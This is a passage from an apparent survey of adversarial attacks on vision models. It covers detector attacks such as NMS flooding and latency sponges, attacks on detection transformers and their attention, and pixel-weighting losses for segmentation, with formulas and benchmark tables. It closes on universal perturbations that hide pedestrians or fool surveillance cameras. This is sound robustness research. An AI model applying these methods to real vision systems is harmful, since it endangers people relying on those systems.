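On Faster R-CNN, TOG reduces mAP only slightly more than DAG does, to 2.64 compared with 3.56. TOG takes 1.68 seconds per image, about a fifth of DAG's time, but its changes are more visible. It alters about 98% of the pixels, and its images score 0.862 on structural similarity, compared with 0.999 for DAG.

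Winter and colleagues reran the attack in 2026 on TOG's own implementation of YOLOv3. The untargeted form was still effective, reducing the mAP from 78.72 to 1.88, although the same images did much less harm to another implementation of YOLOv3. The other forms were far weaker than in 2020, so the untargeted result is safer to rely on. The mAP was 17.22 after the vanishing attack, 37.09 after fabrication, and 20.53 and 16.44 after the two kinds of mislabelling.

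### Flooding non-maximum suppression

Because NMS deletes only boxes that overlap, an attacker can make it keep duplicate boxes by shrinking them. Take two boxes of the same height, each 100 pixels wide, with centres 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, so NMS at a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them. If both shrink to a width of 30 pixels, the IoU drops to 10/50, or 0.2, and NMS keeps both.

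Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, built an attack on this weakness. On a 416 by 416 image, YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes, and the attack tries to get as many as possible through to the final output. Wang and colleagues compared three losses. All three push each box's score towards 1, so that the box survives the confidence cut-off. The first also lowers the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, which is expensive because 10,647 boxes make about 57 million pairs. The second shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart. The third only shrinks them:

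f₃ = average over boxes of [ (score − 1)² + (box area / image area)² ]

The third loss, the simplest, worked best. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ten images and varied how far the loss had to fall for the attack to count as successful. The third loss succeeded on all ten images when the required fall was 60% or less, and on four at 90%. The first loss failed on all ten at 80% and above. Even with the third loss, the attack took about 22 minutes per image, so an attacker would need to prepare it in advance.

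Wang and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 made at least 90% of the output boxes false even at its weakest setting, and up to 99.9% at its strongest. It lowered mAP from between 45 and 59 to between 0 and 17.8. These figures come from only 10 to 100 COCO images per setting, and the attack has no fixed perturbation budget. By their own distortion measure, the strongest setting, which produced the 99.9% figure, changed images about a hundred times as much as the weakest.

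Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, doesn't help. Shrunken boxes hardly overlap, so it barely lowers their scores. In Wang and colleagues' test with soft-NMS, the share of false boxes reached 100%.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, used the same weakness to slow a detector down. For images of a given size, YOLO's network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever the picture shows, and only the work in NMS varies. If no boxes overlap, NMS compares the highest-scoring box with all the others, then the next box with all that remain, and so on, making n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. This growth is quadratic, although Shapira and colleagues describe it as factorial. NMS makes 3,160 comparisons for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

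Their loss has three weighted terms:

- The first raises the score of every candidate below the confidence cut-off, and stops counting a candidate once it passes, much as DAG drops targets it has already corrupted.
- The second shrinks the boxes that pass.
- The third rewards the attack for keeping the original detections in place, so that the output still looks plausible.

A single perturbation was computed on 1,500 images and tested on 500 others, so an attacker can add it to live video without further calculation.

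The first and third terms conflict, and the results depend heavily on how they are weighted. On driving scenes, a clean image produces about 80 candidates for NMS, which takes 2.2 milliseconds. A version of the attack that protected the real objects produced 9,000 candidates, and NMS took 13 milliseconds, with 77% of the original detections kept. With no weight on protection and a larger budget, the attack produced 19,200 candidates and NMS took 37.1 milliseconds, but only 18% of the original detections survived.

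In the video test, the time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, cutting the rate from about 40 frames per second to about 16. Nearly all the extra time went into NMS. Shapira and colleagues call the rise in time per frame a 251% increase, but the new time is 251% of the old, an increase of about 150%. They used the version without protection for this test. The stealthier version, which preserved 77% of objects, made detection only about 45% slower.

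Protecting the real objects worked on road scenes partly because such scenes have a regular layout. The attack learned to place its false objects at the sides of the image, where cars and signs are rare. On the more varied images of Pascal VOC, the protective version sent only 3,000 candidates to NMS.

A perturbation computed on YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but it stopped them from detecting 90% and 95% of the objects, respectively. An attack that fails to slow a detector can therefore still make objects vanish from its output. Winter and colleagues saw far less damage when they ran the attack on YOLOv3 with the unprotected settings, where mAP fell by only 16% of its clean value. They attribute this to the attack's aim of preserving detections, but the settings they report give that aim no weight, so the cause is probably something else.

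Two possible defences are to limit the processing time for each frame and to cap the number of candidates. Shapira and colleagues argue that both may help the attacker, because a time limit interrupts detection and a cap may discard real objects.

### AFOG and detection transformers

DETR and its successors still output boxes and classes, although they have no list of anchors to attack and most have no NMS to flood. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) attacks both outputs with a method called AFOG. Its loss sums a box term and a class term over all the objects that the model detects in the clean image. AFOG treats these detections as correct, so it needs no human annotations.

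AFOG differs from plain PGD in how it builds the perturbation. It keeps two arrays the size of the image, a perturbation P and a weight map A, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

x′ = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

P starts as random noise within the budget, and A starts at 1 everywhere. Each step updates both using the gradient of the loss. P changes by a fixed amount per pixel, as in PGD, while A changes in proportion to a normalised gradient. If P is 4 levels at some pixel and A has grown to 1.5, the pixel changes by 6 levels. If A has grown to 3, the projection cuts the change from 12 levels to the budget of 8. A can therefore bring influential pixels to the limit sooner and damp the others, but it cannot push any pixel past the budget.

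Yahn and colleagues call A an attention map, but it is separate from the detector's attention layers, so AFOG also works on convolutional models. The paper's equations add the gradient, while its pseudocode subtracts it. Adding is correct because the loss, as they define it, grows as the model loses confidence in its original detections.

Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG for ten steps on 5,000 COCO images against twelve detection transformers, which range from about 40 million to over a billion parameters. In the table, R50 and R101 are convolutional networks with 50 and 101 layers. They serve as the backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into features. An asterisk marks backbones that Yahn and colleagues combined with DINO, a later relative of DETR. The vanishing and fabrication variants of AFOG follow the same idea as TOG's.

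| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| R50* | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet* | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt* | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Swin-L* | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| InternImage* | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
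| FocalNet* | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| EVA* | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The vanishing variant was stronger than AFOG on every detector except DETR-R50. It brought AlignDETR and DETA below 4, though both look fairly robust in the AFOG column. A high score after one attack can mean that the attack used the wrong loss for that model.

The weight map is a prominent part of AFOG but adds little to the attack. Yahn and colleagues compared AFOG with and without the map and found that it improved the attack by 15.1% on average and by at most 30.6%, on InternImage. These are percentages of the small score that remains after the attack. On InternImage, where AFOG leaves a score of 7.3, the map probably accounts for about three points of a total fall of nearly 50, and the summed loss and the ten PGD steps cause most of the fall.

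The paper also reports an improvement of 82.7% over the next strongest attack on Swin-L. That attack left an mAP of 42.3, but it was a transfer attack, while AFOG had full access to the model it attacked. The paper's figure of 28.6 for DAG on DETR-R50 is also a transfer result, copied from another study that used twice the budget. Neither comparison shows which method is better under equal conditions. The comparison with TOG on convolutional detectors is fairer, since both attacks have full access and the same budget. AFOG was slightly stronger on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN, and TOG was stronger on YOLOv3.

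When AFOG fails, the detector usually still finds the main subject of the picture. In one example, the weight map concentrated on a distant person at the edge of the image. The attack produced many false detections there, but the detector still found the objects in the foreground.

### What resizing does to AFOG

Detectors usually resize an image before processing it. AFOG computes its perturbation on the resized image, so it assumes the attacker can change the image after that step. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG without that assumption by attacking DETR on Pascal VOC images with a budget of 30 levels, almost four times the original budget. DETR's mAP was 13.23 when the attacked images stayed at the size AFOG had used, and 66.56 when they were resized to their original dimensions. DETR scores 80.3 on clean images in the same benchmark, so resizing removed most of the damage.

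DETR normally enlarges an image until its shorter side is 800 pixels. This gives a Pascal VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels about four and a half times as many pixels, and AFOG can change each one separately. Shrinking the image back to its original size blends neighbouring pixels, so adjacent changes of +8 and −8 cancel out. The detector then enlarges the smoothed image again.

This is a strong objection to AFOG as a threat to systems that receive images from outside, such as a website that accepts uploads. It is a weaker objection to AFOG as a measure of the model's fragility, because the detector does fail on the perturbed input. Winter and colleagues did not try an attack that accounts for the resizing. Ordinary resizing is a weighted average of pixels, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and optimise the small image directly.

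Some attacks on detectors weaken less when the image is resized. Chow and colleagues computed TOG perturbations for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels and then resized the images. The mAP rose from 0.56 at the original size to 14.93 at 384 pixels and 25.26 at 352, still far below the clean score of about 83. They used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies pixels instead of blending them, because they found it preserved the perturbation better. Smoother resizing could weaken the attack more.

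### An attack on the encoder's attention

AFOG's loss depends only on the detector's output. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, August 2026) instead describes an attack on a calculation inside the model.

In DETR, the backbone turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, called tokens. Six encoder layers then combine information across tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes one logit per token in the grid, turns these logits into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' contents. A token on a dog's ear might put most of its weight on tokens from the rest of the dog. The decoder then uses the result to find and name the objects.

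The attack runs the detector on the clean image and selects the tokens inside any detected box with a score above 0.5. For each selected token, it corrupts a copy of the row of attention logits in the last encoder layer and uses the result as a target. PGD then minimises the squared difference between the actual logits and the target, for ten steps with a budget of 8 levels. The loss has no term for boxes, object scores or labels.

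Jayasundara and colleagues corrupted the logits in four ways. Dispersion sets all logits to zero, so every token gets equal weight. Re-ranking reverses their order. Peak-suppression moves the highest value to the token that had the lowest and flattens the rest. Permutation shuffles the values at random. The second column of the table shows each one applied to a made-up row of four logits. The other columns give mAP on COCO.

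| Goal | Example row | DETR-R50 | DINO with Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (3, 1, 0, −1) | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise, same budget | | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | (0, 2, 3, 4) | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak-suppression | (−1, −1, −1, 3) | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation | (0, 3, −1, 1) | 2.58 | 9.22 |

DINO uses deformable attention, in which each token attends to a few learned positions instead of the whole grid. The attack needs no redesign because it can also corrupt the weights on those positions.

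With the same budget and number of steps, AFOG left 4.1 points on DETR-R50 and 7.3 on DINO with Swin-L. The new attack's headline figures, 0.97 and 1.44, use the best of its four goals for each model. When Jayasundara and colleagues used dispersion as the goal for all eight detectors, the attack's advantage over AFOG was often small. It left 11.56 points on the EVA backbone, against AFOG's 12.2, and was slightly weaker than AFOG on ConvNeXt, leaving 3.98 against 3.9. The large gains were on the two DETR models, where dispersion left less than 1 point.

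Attacking the logits works much better than attacking the softmax weights. With dispersion on DETR-R50, attacking the weights left an mAP of 7.96, compared with 0.97 for the logits. If one weight is 0.99, its gradient with respect to its own logit is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so PGD gets almost no signal from the rows it most needs to change. The choice of layer matters less. The last encoder layer was the best single target, but attacking any one of the other five still brought the mAP down to between 2.57 and 7.36.

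Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention, since four very different corruptions all ruin detection and random noise does not. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the attack works. The perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, and it may damage the features there as much as the attention. Random noise is a weak control because it follows no gradient. A better control would use the same ten steps to attack another internal layer, such as the backbone's output, but the paper doesn't include one.

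The perturbations transfer to some extent between the two designs. Those computed on DETR-R50 reduced DINO with the same backbone from 49.2 to 12.19, and those computed on that DINO model reduced DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 12.35. Jayasundara and colleagues do not report results after resizing attacked images to their original size, which undid most of AFOG's effect on DETR.

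## Flipping every pixel label in semantic segmentation

In semantic segmentation, an attacker only has to corrupt pixel labels, but a single perturbation must flip hundreds of thousands of them. The simplest attack uses PGD to increase the average cross-entropy over all pixels, but much of the increase comes from pixels the model already mislabels. DAG avoids this by dropping those pixels, but it doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Tests with a fixed limit mostly kept using the plain average until about 2022.

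### Early attacks and the belief in robust segmentation

The first attacks on segmentation reused methods for classifiers. Fischer and colleagues (2017) applied the least-likely-class method, according to the overview in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024). The attacker finds the class with the lowest predicted probability and lowers the loss for that class.

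*Houdini* (Cisse, Adi and colleagues, 2017) aims to lower the score itself. A score such as mIoU is based on counts of correct pixels, so it changes only when some pixel's top class changes. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD cannot use it. Houdini replaces the score with a loss that has useful gradients and fits the task's performance measure. Cisse and colleagues used it to fool models for segmentation, human pose estimation and speech recognition, whose measure is based on the share of wrong words. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), their speech perturbations also fooled Google Voice, whose internals they could not inspect.

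Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight network designs on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes with budgets from 0.25 to 32 levels, and recorded what share of its clean IoU each network kept. Networks built on ResNet, a design with shortcut connections between layers, generally kept more than networks built on VGG. Size made little difference, as E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of parameters, lost about as large a share of its IoU as a network of 512.6 megabytes. The differences between networks shrank under the stronger iterative attack because all of them did poorly.

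Later researchers disagree about what this paper led people to believe. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) write in *TsallisPGD* that it helped create a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Arnab and colleagues do credit some networks with "inherent robustness", but in that passage they are comparing segmentation networks with each other. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) took from it the narrower lesson that perturbations computed on one segmentation network do little harm to another. They add that their own earlier work overturned that view with a method that makes perturbations transfer better.

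Attacks that stop early can make a segmentation model look more robust than it is. Arnab and colleagues ran their iterative attack for only five steps at a budget of 4 levels and ten steps at 8. Longer attacks did far more damage to a published PSPNet, a common segmentation network, that had been trained on attacked images with a method called DDC-AT. Its mIoU on clean Pascal VOC images is about 76. At a budget of 8 levels, Gu and colleagues measured 28.46 after ten steps of PGD and 10.51 after 100. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, measured 1.3 after 300 steps of SegPGD and 0.0 with their own attacks.

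Attacking a segmentation model takes a better loss and more steps than attacking a classifier, but with both, ordinary segmentation models break just as easily. Croce and colleagues list an ordinary image classifier, ConvNeXt-T, that scores 80.9% on clean images and 0.0% at a budget of 4 levels. They also attacked an ordinary segmentation network with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, which labels 93.4% of pixels correctly on clean Pascal VOC images and 4.9% at a budget of 1 level.

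### What cross-entropy does with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and two possible classes. The model gives the true class a probability of 0.01 at the first pixel, which is already misclassified, and 0.9 at the second, which is still classified correctly. An attacker who wants every label wrong should now focus only on flipping the second pixel's label.

The cross-entropy gradient on the true class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. With two classes, the gradient on the other logit is the same size. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 therefore has a gradient of size 0.99 on each logit, about ten times the 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9, and so has about ten times the influence.

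PGD passes these gradients back to the image, adds them up and keeps only the sign. Suppose raising one colour value moves the misclassified pixel further from its true label and the correctly classified pixel closer to its own, changing both logits by the same amount. The gradients sum to 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, so the attack raises the value. This adds no new wrong label and makes the correctly classified pixel harder to flip.

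The loss values are just as misleading. Lowering the misclassified pixel's true-class probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises its cross-entropy by 2.3, while lowering the correctly classified pixel's from 0.9 to 0.49, which flips its label, raises it by only 0.6. Gu and colleagues tracked the loss from both groups of pixels during attacks on real networks and found that the already misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total.

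In segmentation, an attack can raise the average loss for hundreds of steps while the number of wrong pixels hardly grows. An attack on a classifier never faces this trade-off between raising the loss and flipping more labels, because a classifier outputs only one label.

### Rules for weighting the pixels

**SegPGD.** Gu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but split it into two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss of the pixels still right) + λ · (loss of the pixels already wrong)

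λ = (t − 1) / (2T) at step t of T

At the first step λ is 0, so only the pixels that are still correctly classified count toward the loss. λ then rises linearly to just under 0.5, where correctly and wrongly classified pixels count almost equally. Gu and colleagues also tried two curved schedules, which worked about as well.

SegPGD does not keep λ at 0 because an attack that ignores flipped pixels can accidentally flip them back, and the SegPGD paper reports that λ = 0 works poorly for this reason. The paper also describes DAG as the case λ = 0 and reports that SegPGD beats it. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting, because DAG also uses raw logits instead of cross-entropy and has no perturbation budget.

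In the two-pixel example, SegPGD gives the correctly classified pixel the larger gradient only while λ is below about 0.09, which covers the first 18% of the steps. By the last step, the misclassified pixel again has almost ten times the influence.

Croce and colleagues use masked cross-entropy, which gives every misclassified pixel a weight of zero throughout the attack, although Gu and colleagues advise against this. They acknowledge that flipped pixels may revert, but in their tests this was the strongest single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 settings. The disagreement most likely comes from differences in the optimisation. Croce and colleagues ran 300 steps of a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, so the attack has time to flip a pixel again if it reverts and re-enters the loss. Gu and colleagues ran at most 100 steps of fixed size.

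*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) introduced an attack for pixel-wise prediction tasks in general. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's output at that pixel and the ideal output, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the output is softmax probabilities and there are two classes, this factor is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability of the true class. The factor is close to 1 for a confidently right pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one, and it changes smoothly in between.

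**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** This loss, which Croce and colleagues also use, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the ideal output. In terms of the true class's probability p, it comes to

L = ln 2 + ½ · [ p · ln p − (1 + p) · ln(1 + p) ]

The loss is 0 when p is 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when p is 0. Because of this limit, a few badly misclassified pixels can't dominate the average, as they can with cross-entropy, which has no maximum. The gradient also fades to zero as p does. Croce and colleagues point out that this vanishing gradient would be a serious flaw in training a classifier, because the most confident mistakes would produce no correction.

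**TsallisPGD.** Matyasko and colleagues published this attack in May 2026. It uses a family of losses with one adjustable number, q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The gradient of this loss equals the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the factor becomes 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0, the loss is 1 − p and the factor is p. In the example, setting q = 0 shrinks the wrong pixel's gradient to 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the right pixel's to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The right pixel now has about nine times the influence of the wrong one, which nearly reverses the ratio under cross-entropy.

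The number q also determines which pixels have the largest gradient. With two classes, the gradient peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0 for q = 1. Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values between −3 and 1. On one robustly trained network at a budget of 12 levels, cross-entropy left 52.4% of pixels correctly classified and the best fixed value left 31.5%. No fixed value was best overall, so they raise q linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. They chose this range on separate validation images and kept it for every model. With this schedule, the correctly classified pixel in the example has the larger gradient for the first 83% of the steps, compared with 18% in SegPGD.

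**Erosion Attack.** Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, work in the opposite order. Their attack, from January 2026, starts with pixels that are right but unsure and spreads to the confident ones. It counts only correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below a threshold that grows with the step number t:

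τ = 1 − (1 − 0.8) · e^(−0.8t)

The threshold starts at 0.8, rises to 0.91 after one step and passes 0.99 after four. From then on, the attack is close to masked cross-entropy, differing mainly in its fixed weights of 0.7 for pixels on objects and 0.3 for background pixels.

Song and colleagues base this order on an experiment in which attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had almost no effect, from which they conclude that such pixels are stable. But the gradient of their cross-entropy loss is zero at p = 1, so the attack would have failed on those pixels even if they were fragile. The gradient of a loss on raw logits, such as DAG's, does not vanish there. Song and colleagues also found that attacking only object pixels lowered mIoU more than attacking all pixels. On Pascal VOC, this is partly because 20 of the 21 classes averaged in mIoU are objects.

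On Pascal VOC with a budget of 8 levels, the attack brought mIoU below 5 in seven steps and below 3 in ten. It beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every length from 3 to 50 steps. Song and colleagues did not compare it with plain masked cross-entropy, so it is unclear how much the growing threshold helps.

Maag and Fischer (2024), in *Uncertainty-Weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, also favour the pixels that are easiest to perturb and give no weight to those already confidently wrong. All of these rules limit the influence of confidently wrong pixels for at least part of the attack. Researchers have not settled whether to start with the easy pixels or the confident ones. Matyasko and colleagues did not test the Erosion Attack.

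The table below gives each rule's gradient with respect to each logit for the two example pixels. The CosPGD values are calculated with the cosine factor held constant, and the Erosion Attack values apply when both pixels lie on objects.

| Rule | Wrong pixel (p = 0.01) | Right pixel (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.10 |
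| SegPGD, halfway | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| CosPGD | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| TsallisPGD, first step (q = −2) | 0.000001 | 0.073 |
| TsallisPGD, q = 0 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| TsallisPGD, last step (q = 1) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Erosion Attack, threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Erosion Attack, threshold above 0.9 | 0 | 0.07 |

### SEA and the attack on mIoU

Croce and colleagues combined three losses, including the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses, into a test called SEA (Segmentation Ensemble Attack). The masked loss works better at large budgets and Jensen-Shannon at small ones. On one robustly trained network, the masked loss left 31.5% of pixels correctly labeled at a budget of 12 levels, against 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon. At 4 levels, the figures were 89.2% and 88.7%. Croce and colleagues suspect that at a large budget, flipped pixels end up so far from the true class that they rarely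 revert, so the attack can safely ignore them. At a small budget, many pixels sit near the boundary between classes, so the attack can't ignore them.

The remaining loss returns to Houdini's goal of attacking mIoU. Benchmarks compute mIoU over the whole test set, so an attacker who handles one image at a time cannot optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues use a bound instead. For a class s, let TP be the number of pixels of that class that the model labels correctly, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other pixels it wrongly assigns to s. Then

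IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the model gets right. The average of these shares over classes is at least as high as mIoU, so lowering it also lowers the highest value mIoU can take. To lower it, the attack divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels of its class in the training set. If the set has 9,000 background pixels and 1,000 cat pixels, a cat pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel. In 15 of the 18 settings that Croce and colleagues tested, this loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks they compared, though it often left more pixels right overall.

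SEA runs each loss for 300 steps and shrinks the perturbation budget along the way. For a final budget of 8 levels, it runs 90 steps at 16 levels, 90 at 12 and 120 at 8, and moves the perturbation back inside the new budget at each change. Croce and colleagues added this because attacks run entirely at the final budget sometimes got stuck. In nearly every test, shrinking the budget worked better than both a single 300-step run at a fixed budget and three 100-step restarts. Going from 300 to 500 steps lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points.

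When the score is pixel accuracy, SEA combines the results by taking the most damaging of the three perturbations for each image. mIoU depends on all the images together, so SEA starts with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on its own, then goes through the images in random order and swaps in another attack's perturbation wherever that lowers the overall mIoU. The result usually stops changing after five to ten rounds.

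SEA also attacks background pixels, which Xie and colleagues left out of DAG's loss in 2017. Croce and colleagues argue that an attacker could not realistically limit changes to non-background pixels, and they train their models with a background class. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, adding the background class barely changed accuracy on the other classes.

The attacker can also choose which wrong label the pixels get. Croce and colleagues pushed the predictions for every pixel of an ADE20K photograph towards "grass" or "sky". Changes of at most 2 levels completely altered the output of an ordinary network.

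### The attacks on equal terms

Croce and colleagues report that SEA lowers pixel accuracy by up to 17.2 points more than SegPGD and up to 28.5 points more than CosPGD. These gaps reflect differences in both the losses and the optimization, because they ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD at a fixed budget, but ran their own losses with the self-adjusting version of PGD and the shrinking budget.

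Matyasko and colleagues removed that difference by giving six losses the same optimiser, the same shrinking budget and 300 steps. The table shows the percentage of pixels still labelled correctly in six of their 21 settings, where lower means a stronger attack. An asterisk marks networks that Croce and colleagues trained on attacked images.

| Network, dataset and budget in levels | Clean | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
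|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| PSPNet, VOC, 0.5 | 91.9 | 23.1 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| PSPNet with DDC-AT, VOC, 0.5 | 94.1 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| UPerNet*, VOC, 8 | 92.7 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| UPerNet*, VOC, 12 | 92.7 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Segmenter*, ADE20K, 12 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
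| Average rank, all 21 settings | | 5.95 | 4.05 | 2.81 | 3.71 | 2.43 | 1.38 |

Plain cross-entropy is the weakest attack in every row. It trails the others most on ordinary networks at tiny budgets and on robust networks at large ones, and only slightly where most pixels resist any attack, as in the UPerNet row at 8 levels. The other five attacks are much closer together, so replacing plain cross-entropy matters much more than which replacement is used. TsallisPGD has the best average rank, but in these rows it beats masked cross-entropy by at most 1.1 points and is slightly worse in three.

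The optimiser accounts for a good part of SEA's advantage over older attacks. On the robust UPerNet at 12 levels, CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correctly labelled in tests by Croce and colleagues but 34.6% in tests by Matyasko and colleagues. For SegPGD, the figures were 45.3% and 35.9%. The Jensen-Shannon and masked losses were run with the better optimiser in both sets of tests, and their results agree to within 0.2 points between the two sets. CosPGD looks weaker than SegPGD in the first set and stronger in the second, so the earlier paper's ranking of these two attacks is probably wrong.

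Matyasko and colleagues did not compare TsallisPGD's leading mIoU results with SEA's class-balanced loss, which Croce and colleagues designed for that metric. The balanced loss gives the lower mIoU in seven of the nine settings on robustly trained networks that the two papers share, for example 6.7 against 9.7 on the robust UPerNet at 12 levels. The full SEA ensemble is stronger still. In that same setting it leaves 28.1% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 5.5, but it takes three times as much computation as one TsallisPGD run.

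### The smallest perturbation that flips 99% of the pixels

These attacks all fix the perturbation budget, and their success is measured by how many labels change. Rony and colleagues instead look for the smallest perturbation that flips 99% of the labelled pixels in each image. Their method treats each pixel as a separate constraint with its own penalty weight, which rises while the model still labels the pixel correctly. This is another way to weight the pixels, but the weights adapt during the attack instead of following a formula.

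DAG's median perturbations are at least sixteen times as large as those of the minimum-size attack. At its original setting, a single DAG step changes the most affected colour value about as much as the minimum-size attack's entire perturbation does. DAG's active target set avoids wasted effort but does not limit the size of the perturbation.

A minimum-size attack can also fail badly. Croce and colleagues compared the method of Rony and colleagues with their own on 160 Pascal VOC images. They counted an image as robust if the attack could not mislabel 99% of its pixels within a given budget. On an ordinary network the attacks performed about equally. On a robustly trained version of the same network, the method of Rony and colleagues, run for 500 steps with its default settings, left 77% of images robust at a budget of 32 levels. PGD with masked cross-entropy left none after 300 steps. A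 perturbation of 32 levels is plainly visible, so the 77% reflects a failure of the attack much more than the strength of the model.

The 99% rule also does not count partial damage. An attack that mislabels 98% of the pixels in every image would score zero, although the output would be useless. The share of pixels still labeled correctly at a fixed perturbation budget is easier to interpret when judging a model.

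### Seventy-six models under attack

Most of these experiments cover a handful of networks, but *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 segmentation models across four datasets. It attacks the models with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps each and records the lowest mIoU that any of the attacks produces.

At a budget of 8 levels, almost every model failed completely. The team had hoped to learn which designs resist attacks best, but the scores were too close to zero to compare. The attacks were weak by current standards, using 20 steps compared with SEA's 900. Stronger attacks could only lower the scores, so the finding of near-total failure still holds.

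Under an l2 budget the models held up slightly better, and those with higher clean scores tended to keep more of their score under attack. Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage showed some resistance. Mask2Former was more robust than InternImage under both kinds of budget despite having far fewer parameters, so size does not fully explain the differences. These differences are less certain than the failures at 8 levels, because a model that keeps part of its score after 20 attack steps may be robust or the attack may not have finished. Longer runs might narrow the gap between designs.

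## One fixed perturbation for many images and prompts

The strongest segmentation attacks take hundreds of steps to compute a perturbation for a single image, which is too slow to disrupt a live camera feed. For a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern in advance on a set of training images, then adds it unchanged to every later image. Shapira and colleagues' attack on YOLO's processing time already worked this way.

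Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea of one fixed perturbation for many images in 2017, for image classifiers. Their algorithm takes the training images one at a time, adjusts the pattern whenever it fails to fool the classifier, and stops once the pattern works on most of them. The attacker cannot choose which wrong label the classifier gives. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to pixel labels and let the attacker choose them. They note that such a pattern was not guaranteed to exist, since neighbouring labels depend on overlapping windows of the image.

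### Imposing a scene or erasing pedestrians

Metzen and colleagues gave the attacker two goals. The static goal is to make the network output one fixed label map whatever the camera sees. A burglar could use it against a fixed surveillance camera, so that the system keeps reporting an empty shop. The dynamic goal is to hide one class, such as pedestrians, and leave the rest of the output alone. To build the target output, the attacker takes the network's prediction on the clean image and gives each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. A person standing on a pavement in front of a house is then labelled partly as pavement and partly as building.

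For either goal, the attack lowers the cross-entropy between the network's output and the chosen label map, averaged over m training images:

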